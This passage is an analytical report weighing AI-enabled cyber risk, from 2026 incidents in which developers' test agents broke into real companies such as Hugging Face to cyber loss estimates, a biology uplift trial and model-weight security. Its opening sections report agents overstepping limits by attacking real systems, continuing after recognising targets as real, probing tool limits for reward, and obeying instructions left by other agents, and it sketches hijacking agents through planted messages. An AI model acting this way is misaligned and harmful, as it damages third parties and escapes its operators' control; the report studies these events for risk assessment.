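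The other reading classifies incidents by their cause. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so arresting criminals or closing their accounts could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which rewarded the model as it increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools. Its proposed remedies include rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI and one of the outside investigators both call the incident a "warning shot". The investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last such warning.

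Anthropic disagrees with this reading of its own incidents, which it considers closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the model's alignment. That is convincing for the research model, which stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after identifying the system as real. In two of those runs, however, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

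Loss of control, as defined at the start, also requires that operators can't readily stop the system. AISI stopped its agents within an hour. OpenAI shut down the tests soon after it understood the July 19 alert, so for most of the incident its problem was that it hadn't noticed. The events of early July are closer to the definition, because OpenAI found an intrusion and applied fixes, yet agents were back on the internet within days. But OpenAI could still have switched off the whole test at any time, so the Hugging Face case is better described as a serious lapse of control than as a loss of control.

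#### Where the Delphi study would put them

The Delphi study classifies harms by whether they required a person to use AI as a weapon, and most of these cases are clear under that rule. Nobody used the agents that way against Hugging Face, so the intrusion falls under "dangerous capabilities". Anthropic's staff did tell Claude to attack, but the intended target was a fictional company, so the harm to real companies was an accident and falls in the same category.

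If a criminal had given OpenAI's agents the same target, the rule would have moved the case to "weapons and cyberattacks", even though Hugging Face might have seen much the same activity in its logs. The category therefore depends on whether a criminal directed the agents, which the victim may be unable to find out. Hugging Face didn't know for at least four days after the attack ended.

A failure of control could also easily become a hijacking. AISI's agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left in public, and OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. A criminal could leave similar messages where uncontrolled agents might find them. That would let the criminal hijack the agents without breaking into the laboratory, though nobody has reported this happening in these incidents.

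### What the incidents show about severity

The break-ins are stronger evidence of ability than most simulated attacks, because the targets were real companies and at least one of them was defending itself. Hugging Face detected the intruders, partly with the help of AI, and removed them. But when its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

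The known damage was small: a handful of datasets and code repositories at Hugging Face, a few hundred database rows and some stolen credentials in Anthropic's cases, and 15 systems that briefly ran a malicious package. This is far below the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe. But the agents were trying to pass tests and had no reason to demand a ransom or shut systems down. An attacker with the same access to Hugging Face could have tried to tamper with models that other organisations download. The small losses are therefore weak evidence of how much damage attackers could do with the same abilities.

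A hostile group would still have had trouble repeating the attack in July. It would have needed a comparable model without safeguards and enough computing power to run hundreds of agents for days. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon. Such an attack will still take computing power, but a group that has already chosen its target wouldn't need agents to spend days trying to fool a scoring program.

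Accidents look less likely among ordinary customers. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies are describing their own products, but their claims are consistent with the disclosed cases, which all came from tests with safeguards switched off.

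The disclosures probably understate how often such break-ins had happened. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement, and two of its agents' victims had noticed nothing. OpenAI connected its alert to Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Developers that haven't checked their old tests, or whose agents attacked companies with weaker monitoring, would have had nothing to disclose.

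The Delphi, Allianz, Forecasting Research Institute and national security surveys closed before these disclosures. The Delphi panel rated "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" as almost equally severe, so even a modest reaction to the summer's incidents could separate the two ratings. Under the study's own rule, "dangerous capabilities" would then move ahead.

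## How much damage a cyber operation can do

Governments and criminals who set out to steal or disrupt have caused far larger losses than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those losses help us judge whether hackers could cause harm that the Delphi study classes as catastrophic, for example more than $100 billion in damage or more than 1 million deaths. No well-documented cyberattack has reached either threshold.

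### What the costliest events cost

Published estimates measure different things. Economic estimates are meant to include everything the victims lost, such as sales and working time. Insured losses are only what insurers expect to pay, and theft figures are the value of what the thieves took.

NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to Mint's *Unexpectedly, the cost of big cyber-attacks is falling*. The figure comes from a White House assessment whose method the government never published. The risk-modelling company Cyence gave an early estimate of $4 billion for WannaCry, an outbreak of file-locking malware in the same year. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber events, modelled the attack that halted the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

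The most expensive event of 2026 with a published estimate was an accidental failure of Microsoft's email and office services in November. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts the cost at about $7 billion. The most expensive attack was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI attributes to North Korean hackers, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*.

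In a second accident, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024 (Doan and Day, 2024). The insurance company Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026).

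| Event | Cause | Duration | Estimated cost | Author and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Self-spreading malware | Spread over a few days | $4 billion | Cyence; early estimate of potential losses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Self-spreading malware that destroyed data | Spread within hours; some victims needed weeks to recover | More than $10 billion | White House, cited by Mint and others; unpublished method |
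| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident: faulty update | Hours to several days | $5.4 billion | Parametrix; large US companies only |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack on one company | Five weeks without production, then a slow recovery | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre; range of £1.6–2.1 billion, UK losses only |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Accident: fault during a network upgrade | About 38 hours | About $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy; early estimate |
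| Binance, 2026 | Theft | Months of preparation | About $6.3 billion | Value of the currency taken; authorities and companies have frozen more than $2.7 billion |

Insured losses can greatly understate the total. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports insured losses from the Microsoft failure estimated at no more than a tenth of the $7 billion. Many policies pay only after a service has been down for eight to twelve hours, and some exclude accidents.

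Annual losses are much larger than the losses from any single event. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the German industry association Bitkom put German companies' losses over twelve months at between €211 billion and €270.8 billion. On that measure, one country passes the financial threshold every year. But Bitkom includes industrial espionage and sabotage, and its total comes from a survey in which 29 per cent of companies suspected an attack they couldn't prove. The lower figure counts only companies that could demonstrate a breach. It is harder to tell whether a single operation could do $100 billion of damage.

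### What $100 billion would take

At $10 billion each, it would take ten NotPetyas, or one that was ten times as large. It would take 40 attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover. A simple formula shows what would have to grow:

total loss = victims × (days of disruption × loss per day + cost of repair)

Suppose a hypothetical attack stops 2,000 companies for ten days. Each company loses $400,000 a day and spends $1 million on repairs, which comes to $5 million per company and $10 billion in total. The cost per company is close to the $4.99 million average for a data breach in IBM's annual study, as reported in Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). The table shows several ways the attack could cost ten times as much.

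| What grows | Victims | Days | Loss per day | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 10 | $400,000 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Victims | 20,000 | 10 | $400,000 | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Days | 2,000 | about 123 | $400,000 | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Loss per day | 2,000 | 10 | $4.9 million | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Repair | 2,000 | 10 | $400,000 | $46 million | $100 billion |
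| All four | 5,000 | 30 | $600,000 | $2 million | $100 billion |

No factor in the last row more than triples, so an attacker who could make an operation moderately worse in every respect wouldn't need anything as extreme as a four-month shutdown.

The number of victims matters less if each loses little. In spring 2026, hackers breached Canvas, software that about 9,000 educational institutions use. Roughly 160 of them were British universities and colleges. Their combined losses were below £10 million, the threshold for the Cyber Monitoring Centre's lowest category, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026). The average British institution therefore lost less than £62,500. The hackers took data and defaced login pages, but teaching could mostly continue.

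Much of the damage from a cyber operation can come from how long the disruption lasts. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates that each week without production cost Jaguar Land Rover's British operations £108 million, or £540 million over five weeks. It then assumed a steady recovery over about 13 weeks. If output averaged half of normal during that time, the recovery would have cost roughly another £700 million, not counting any production made up later, so it probably did more damage than the complete halt.

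Shutting down a single company, such as a carmaker, can't cause losses anywhere near $100 billion, because it would have to stay closed for years and its customers would buy other cars. Shutting down a supplier to millions of companies could cause losses that large. If the Microsoft failure had kept costing the same amount per hour, losses would have reached $100 billion in about 23 days. In practice, the hourly cost would fall as some customers switched to other services and rise as others ran out of ways to cope.

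The four factors also affect each other. If 1,000 repair teams each need ten days per victim, they can restore 1,000 companies in ten days, but 10,000 companies would take 100 days. A similar backlog appeared in October 2026. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) includes a Reuters survey of 16 companies, many of which reported that break-ins had risen by 30 to 100 per cent. On one day that month, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year.

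### Modelled disasters

Insurers use hypothetical scenarios to estimate losses larger than any on record. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business worldwide. They estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion in output over five years. This figure is a weighted average of the losses in three versions of the scenario, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

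Even the lowest figure is 22 times the survey threshold, but the modellers assume that the attack succeeds and spreads rather than forecasting that it will. They compare the damaged economy with a forecast of the same economy without the attack, so the total includes years of lost growth as well as failed payments. The world produces roughly $105 trillion a year, so the $3.5 trillion is about 0.7 per cent of five years' output. Small changes in how far the disruption spreads, or how quickly growth returns, can therefore change the total by trillions of dollars.

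Damage estimates also depend on an assumption about how much business companies lose for good. The US economy produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day. If a payments failure cut this by a tenth for ten days, the initial loss would be $80 billion. The final loss would be $20 billion if customers later made three-quarters of the purchases they had put off, but $60 billion if they made only a quarter. Discussing insurance claims after the Microsoft failure, the lawyer Andrea DeField asked whether companies had lost revenue or only delayed it, according to Infobae.

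*Business Blackout* (2015), an earlier Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario, describes hackers damaging 50 generators and leaving 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. It estimates the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. A real blackout in 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and its direct cost was nearly $10.7 billion in today's money, according to Anderson Economic Group. The scenario's lower estimate is about 23 times that amount, for fewer than twice as many people. Some of the gap comes from counting indirect losses, and much of the rest depends on whether hackers can damage generators so badly that repairs take weeks, instead of just switching them off.

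### Deaths and physical damage

The best evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, but this rose to about 4 in 100 among those already in hospital when an attack began. The paper estimates that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

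The true number is higher, since the study left out patients with other insurance and those taken by ambulance to other hospitals. But even ten times the upper estimate would be fewer than 700 deaths in six years. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no significant rise in deaths at English hospitals that WannaCry infected, although the hospitals admitted fewer patients. Linking an individual death to an attack can also be hard. A London hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that a patient had died after a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier, and that a long wait for a test result was one of several contributing factors.

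Hospitals can often keep treating emergencies without their computers. When ransomware disabled the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems for nine days in February 2026, the center cancelled outpatient surgery but kept its emergency departments open, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026). An attack on many hospitals in one region would be more dangerous, because ambulances would have nowhere else to take patients.

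Hackers can also affect physical equipment. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack destroyed the equipment needed to restore power.

In October 2026, hackers tampered with internet-connected refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets and set some temperatures as high as 50°C. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a second wave in November reached at least nine other European countries. The shops had to throw food away. The losses were small by national standards, but the attackers caused physical effects at hundreds of sites because the owners had bought the same few products. The same method could do far more harm if the shared product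 controlled water treatment.

Even so, no recorded cyberattack has come close to killing a million people. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, which had some 8 million residents. A cyberattack would have to be about 11,000 times as deadly to kill a million. It would probably have to start a war, or cut off a large country's power, clean water or food for weeks despite repeated attempts at repair. Hackers have already come much closer to the financial threshold.

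### Why sceptics doubt a catastrophe

Thomas Rid, a scholar of security and intelligence, argues in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that cyberattacks have been sabotage, espionage or subversion, not war. He defines an act of war as one that is potentially violent, serves a purpose and has a political aim, and he found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. His argument is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass deaths. It has little bearing on the financial threshold, because a country can lose $100 billion without any violence.

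Tom Johansmeyer of the University of Kent, a former executive at an insurance-data company, makes the economic case. He collected cyber events that each cost more than $800 million and had many victims. According to Mint's summary of his findings, about 92 per cent of the losses came before 2009, and he suggests that better security may explain the fall. Hurricane Ian did ten times as much damage as NotPetya, and Hurricane Katrina did nearly 20 times as much.

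In Johansmeyer's data, losses peaked at $110 billion in 2003. If that is right, computer viruses passed the Delphi study's financial threshold more than 20 years ago, yet few people remember the damage as a catastrophe. Most of it was lost productivity, which is hard to measure, so the early figures may be too high. If they are, losses have fallen less since then than Johansmeyer thinks.

His figures stop in 2017. In 2024, he expected the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, to cost less than $2 billion. Its owner, UnitedHealth, later reported costs of about $3.1 billion for that year alone. Even so, the attack was far less costly than NotPetya.

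Sceptics have two other reasons to expect limited damage. First, victims can usually reverse it. In March 2026, hackers wiped the devices connected to the corporate network of Stryker, a US medical-equipment company. Stryker was fully operating again after 21 days, whereas a flooded factory can take years to rebuild. Second, computers differ, so one attack rarely works everywhere. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached machines automatically, with no defender trying to stop it, and still affected fewer than 1 per cent of Windows devices.

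Past warnings have also tended to be too alarming. In 2023, Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House official, said cybercrime would cost the world more than $23 trillion by 2027. That would be around a fifth of the world's annual output.

### What could break the pattern

Those who disagree with the sceptics argue that the record of past attacks comes from a time when attackers were slower and the world depended less on a few suppliers. Their best recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. Researchers used AI to find the flaws, which could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

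Amazon recorded attempts to exploit flaws in PHP four days before PHP's maintainers published fixes on October 21, 2026. Nearly a week after the fixes, 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions and about 11.2 million had updated, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Those counts are approximate because servers report their own versions and some suppliers repair the software without changing the version number. Howard's *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (2026) reports that, according to CyberCube, many products contain PHP without their owners knowing it.

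Sceptics argue that differences between computers should keep the number of possible victims small, but PHP2Shell gave attackers an enormous number. The damage hasn't followed so far. Two weeks after the fixes, attackers had made millions of attempts but insurers had received few claims. Tiago Henriques of the insurer Coalition expects more, since claims normally arrive weeks after break-ins (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*). Coalition sells cyber insurance and so may benefit from such warnings, but the delay he describes is real because a thief may wait before using stolen access. A low count after two weeks is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has passed.

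AI could also make each day of an outage more costly. A company that has replaced its customer-service staff with AI agents can't go back to manual work as easily as the Ukrainian power companies did. Nobody has yet had to measure the cost of a several-week outage of a model that many companies share.

Attackers also have limited time. Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that tried to pay a ransom in October, but the hackers replied that they were too busy and would get back to it later (LB.ua, *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак*, 2026). Negotiating with victims and laundering money still take time, though criminals may hand some of this work to AI too.

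### How far past losses can predict future ones

An unbroken record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the chance of a single $100 billion cyberattack had been 11 per cent every year. A run of 25 years without one would still happen about 5 per cent of the time:

0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in the next five years would be 44 per cent. The lack of a disaster so far is, on its own, only weak evidence against that rate.

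The record of smaller attacks helps narrow the range. By Johansmeyer's figures, at least three attacks in about 25 years cost more than $10 billion: the SoBig and MyDoom viruses of 2003 and 2004, and NotPetya. If attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, a common rough pattern for disasters, we would expect 0.3 attacks costing more than $100 billion in 25 years. That is a chance of about 1.2 per cent a year, or 6 per cent over five years. If AI made the largest attacks three times as frequent, the five-year chance would be about 17 per cent.

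Past losses can support the 6 per cent, with wide uncertainty, but they can't show whether to multiply it by three, by ten or not at all. Counts of recent attacks don't show this either, because AI could make small break-ins more common without increasing the number of large ones. The security company Rapid7 saw 41 per cent more incidents in October 2026 but no increase in critical ones, LB.ua reports, and two other companies, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase in cases from a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *What happened in Black October?*, likewise finds no radical change so far in how much damage hackers can inflict.

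## Whether the risk outranks other AI hazards

Past losses suggest roughly a 6 per cent chance of a $100 billion cyberattack within five years. Whether that makes hackers one of the largest risks depends on how serious the other risks are. Those usually considered are AI-assisted biological weapons, loss of control, concentrated power and disinformation. The table compares them by harm already done, plausible worst case and quality of evidence.

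| Hazard | Harm already observed | Plausible worst case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers using or attacking AI | Thefts and disruption, with AI's share of the losses unknown | Losses above $100 billion; mass deaths only if power, water or food fails for weeks | Real attacks, simulated attacks, long loss records |
| Biological weapons | No publicly confirmed mass-casualty attack that depended on AI | A pandemic that kills millions | One large laboratory trial, knowledge tests, developers' own assessments |
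| Loss of control | The break-ins of 2026, with little known damage | Human extinction | A few incidents, laboratory tests, theory |
| Concentrated power | A few companies control the best models, but nobody has used one to seize a state | Lasting dictatorship | Mostly argument and historical comparison |
| Disinformation | Documented campaigns with uncertain effects | Loss of trust in elections, or political violence | Good experiments on persuasion, little on effects outside them |

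Hacking ranks first among AI risks for observed harm and arguably for strength of evidence, but not for the worst case. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI risks "uneven". They find it robust for cybersecurity weaknesses and harm from AI-generated media, but have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future abilities. Stronger evidence makes a risk easier to estimate but doesn't show that it is larger.

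Evidence about disinformation is limited. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread. The effect of even a successful campaign is hard to measure, because someone who read a false story might have voted the same way without it.

The risk of concentrated power has the least direct evidence. None of the eight risk sections in Bengio and colleagues' report is about it, partly because they narrowed the report to risks that arise from the most advanced AI abilities. But it was the second most common top concern on the Delphi panel, so the omission doesn't show that specialists dismiss the danger.

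The same report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Its evidence ended in December 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed more of those abilities than a reader of the report might expect, although OpenAI could still switch them off.

### Biology: a larger worst case and thinner evidence

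*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

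Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but chance could explain that difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

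That uncertainty matters a great deal when the worst case is a pandemic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that novices have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic within five years without AI, that it would kill 10 million people, and that AI changes the chance by the same factor as in the trial:

- at 1.4, AI adds 0.04 percentage points, or 4,000 expected deaths
- at 2.62, it adds 0.162 points, or 16,200 expected deaths
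- at 0.74, it removes 0.026 points, or 2,600 expected deaths

The first two figures are far above the few dozen Medicare deaths that one study attributed to ransomware. But the 0.1 per cent is invented, and completing a laboratory task doesn't show that someone could carry out an attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, for example. Biology can rank above hacking on expected deaths even if AI's help is modest, but the ranking then depends on a number nobody has measured.

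The developers who added safeguards in 2025 were more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. They couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, but they hadn't found that they would, so their conclusion is compatible with the trial's. Anthropic's 2026 policy also covers models that could replace scarce weapons experts, which a trial with novices can't test. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may get more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer. They also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models, which have improved since the trial. Two of the trial's funders, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on its advisory board, though they had no authority over the design.

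### How stolen and hijacked models could enable other hazards

Listing AI hazards separately may undervalue security, because an attack on an AI system can be the first step towards several other hazards. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes a well-known version of this argument in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation of interviews by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He says that information security matters "no matter what risk of AI you're worried about", because someone who steals a model can retrain it and undo whatever the developer did to make it safe.

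Hacking is more closely linked to some AI hazards than to others. A thief could ask a stolen, unfiltered model for help with a biological weapon, or could run it less carefully than its developer and lose control of it. Some of the barriers that stop people from copying a model's weights out would also stop the model from copying them out itself. Hijacking could help someone seize power if a backdoor gave a government's AI systems a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. The link to disinformation is probably the weakest, since propagandists can already get fluent text from free models.

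How much theft adds to a catastrophe depends on whether the same thing would have happened anyway:

added risk = chance of theft × (chance of catastrophe after theft − chance of the same catastrophe without theft)

The figures in this example are invented and cover a five-year period. The chance that a model is stolen is 30 per cent, and if a model is stolen, the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe is 10 per cent. Loss of control has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and concentrated power has a 1 per cent chance. The table changes only the last term in the formula.

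| Chance of the same catastrophe without theft | Risk added by theft | Rank of theft among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 × (10% − 1%) = 2.7% | First |
| 5% | 0.30 × (10% − 5%) = 1.5% | Second |
| 9% | 0.30 × (10% − 9%) = 0.3% | Third |

Theft drops from first place to last, although it is equally likely in every row and equally dangerous once it happens. People who think free models, jailbreaks and false accounts already give attackers most of what they want will be near the bottom row, while those thinking of an unreleased model that can speed up AI research will be nearer the top.

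Theft can also rank low when the overall danger is higher. The overall chance of this catastrophe is 3.7 per cent in the top row (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%) and 9.3 per cent in the bottom row (0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 10%). Theft adds little in the bottom row because attackers hardly need it.

Another weakness of the argument is that poor security isn't the only problem that enables other hazards. A race between companies can lead them to release unsafe models, and weak government can leave every danger on the list unaddressed. Anyone who counts all the harm that could follow a theft as part of the security risk should also count all the harm that could follow from these problems before comparing them.

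### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose the catastrophe in the top row is a biological attack. A risk register might list "model theft leading to catastrophe" at 3 per cent (30 per cent × 10 per cent) and "biological attack" at 3.7 per cent. Adding the two would give 6.7 per cent, but the true total is 3.7 per cent because the second entry already includes every attack in the first.

The register could avoid this by listing harms by their final event, which would put attacks that follow a theft under the biological entry. That suits a reader who wants to know what is most likely to kill people. The register could instead split the 3.7 per cent by cause, with 3 points for attacks after a theft and 0.7 for the rest. The 3 points would still overstate the benefit of perfect security, because some of those attackers would have succeeded without the stolen model. Preventing every theft would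 lower the total by 2.7 points, to 1 per cent.

Protective measures can also overlap in the risk they reduce. If an attacker needs both a stolen model and DNA from a commercial supplier, blocking either one prevents the attack. A security team and a DNA-screening programme could each truthfully claim to have prevented it, but adding their claims together would count it twice. So a ranking of protective measures can't simply be turned into a ranking of hazards.

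### Where more effort would help

A smaller risk may deserve more money than a larger one if the money achieves more. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to measure this for technical research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated research areas from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with two statements. The statement on importance was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

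O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers. These are the areas closest to the question about hackers, with two others for comparison:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
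| Testing models for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Securing weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |

The experts considered securing model weights as important as testing models for hacking ability. Securing weights ranks far lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. However, testing only reveals dangers, which somebody must then address. Research on preventing concentrated power received too few answers for a score, so the survey doesn't show how it compares with security.

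Only four people rated the security of weights. If one of them had given it two more points for tractability, its product would have risen to 16.88 and its rank from 31st to 17th. About one in ten of the invited researchers took part, and most of those who gave their background worked in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional. They also recommend larger programmes of two to five years for important security problems that are too expensive for a small grant. The ranking is therefore more useful to a charity with $10 million than to a government or a large AI company.

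Two other considerations favour spending on security. First, few people work on it with existential risk in mind. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* estimates that about 120 of them have significantly advanced the field, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. One more specialist usually makes more difference in a small field than in a crowded one. Second, Karnofsky says that computer security is fairly mature, so people can learn it elsewhere and apply it to AI.

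He also argues that partial success is worthwhile. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that even if a theft cost $1 billion, a state could easily afford it. Karnofsky replied that people often fail at difficult operations, and that a few months' delay could matter. In the earlier example, where free models catch up after nine months, delaying the theft from the third month to the seventh would cut the thief's advantage from six months to two.

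*AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* argues that the problem is solvable with enough investment, but that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and development, which is the whole period considered here. The main near-term reason to spend more is therefore to delay the most capable thieves and stop weaker ones.

### What strict security would cost

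Security has drawbacks besides the expense. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, supports protecting weights but takes these drawbacks seriously. If fewer employees can use a model's weights, fewer can help improve it. Dividing research into compartments that are kept secret from other staff leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake or solve a problem. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A company that slowed its research by half to protect itself would fall behind its rivals, and its staff might leave to join them.

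Secrecy can also work against other kinds of safety, because outside researchers can't check the behaviour of a model they aren't allowed to study. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such models bring large benefits to researchers with few resources.

The most serious objection is that strict security could make theft less likely but also concentrate power and make it easier to seize. Only a few companies could meet a rule that required protection against the most capable states, and they might need a government's help. Karnofsky describes his aim as having "the people with good values controlling more of the more powerful AI systems". A critic will ask who chooses those people, and what happens if they are wrong or somebody replaces them.

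Brundage thinks companies should protect fewer things well and accept that research ideas will leak, because an employee can memorise an idea and repeat it in a sentence. Model weights are easier to protect, since nobody can memorise them and most staff can do their work by sending requests to a model without handling the files. Governments could also pay for security tools that all companies share. This approach would preserve much of the openness between researchers, but it wouldn't settle who should control the protected models.

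### Where prominent experts stand

Well-known experts who seem to disagree about hackers are often ranking different things. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those behind an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, that warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter concerns the third claim, about attackers who use AI as a tool, and it calls for urgency without judging hackers a greater danger than pandemics. Both companies also offer AI tools for cyber defence.

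**Geoffrey Hinton**, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, comes closest to putting hackers first. HeadTopics' *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton warnt vor KI-Gefahren*, a German-language summary of a November 2026 interview, lists the dangers he considers most realistic and acute as cyberattacks, biological viruses, election manipulation and mass unemployment. He placed extinction from autonomous AI among the least urgent. Yet in September he warned that, even without a bad actor, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to ..." (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). These statements are compatible if he thinks extinction would be worse but cyberattacks will come sooner.

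Hinton also expects a major incident this year or next, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid or a week-long failure of the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026). Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın babası Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı uyardı* adds that he thinks society could recover. He is mostly ranking the third claim, although an "AI attack" could also mean one that no person directed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. He gave this interview before a screening of a documentary about himself and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

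His view of biology goes further than the laboratory trial supports. According to HeadTopics, he claims experiments show that ordinary people can make viruses with suitable AI tools. In that trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI at the most important stages, though newer or more specialised tools may do better.

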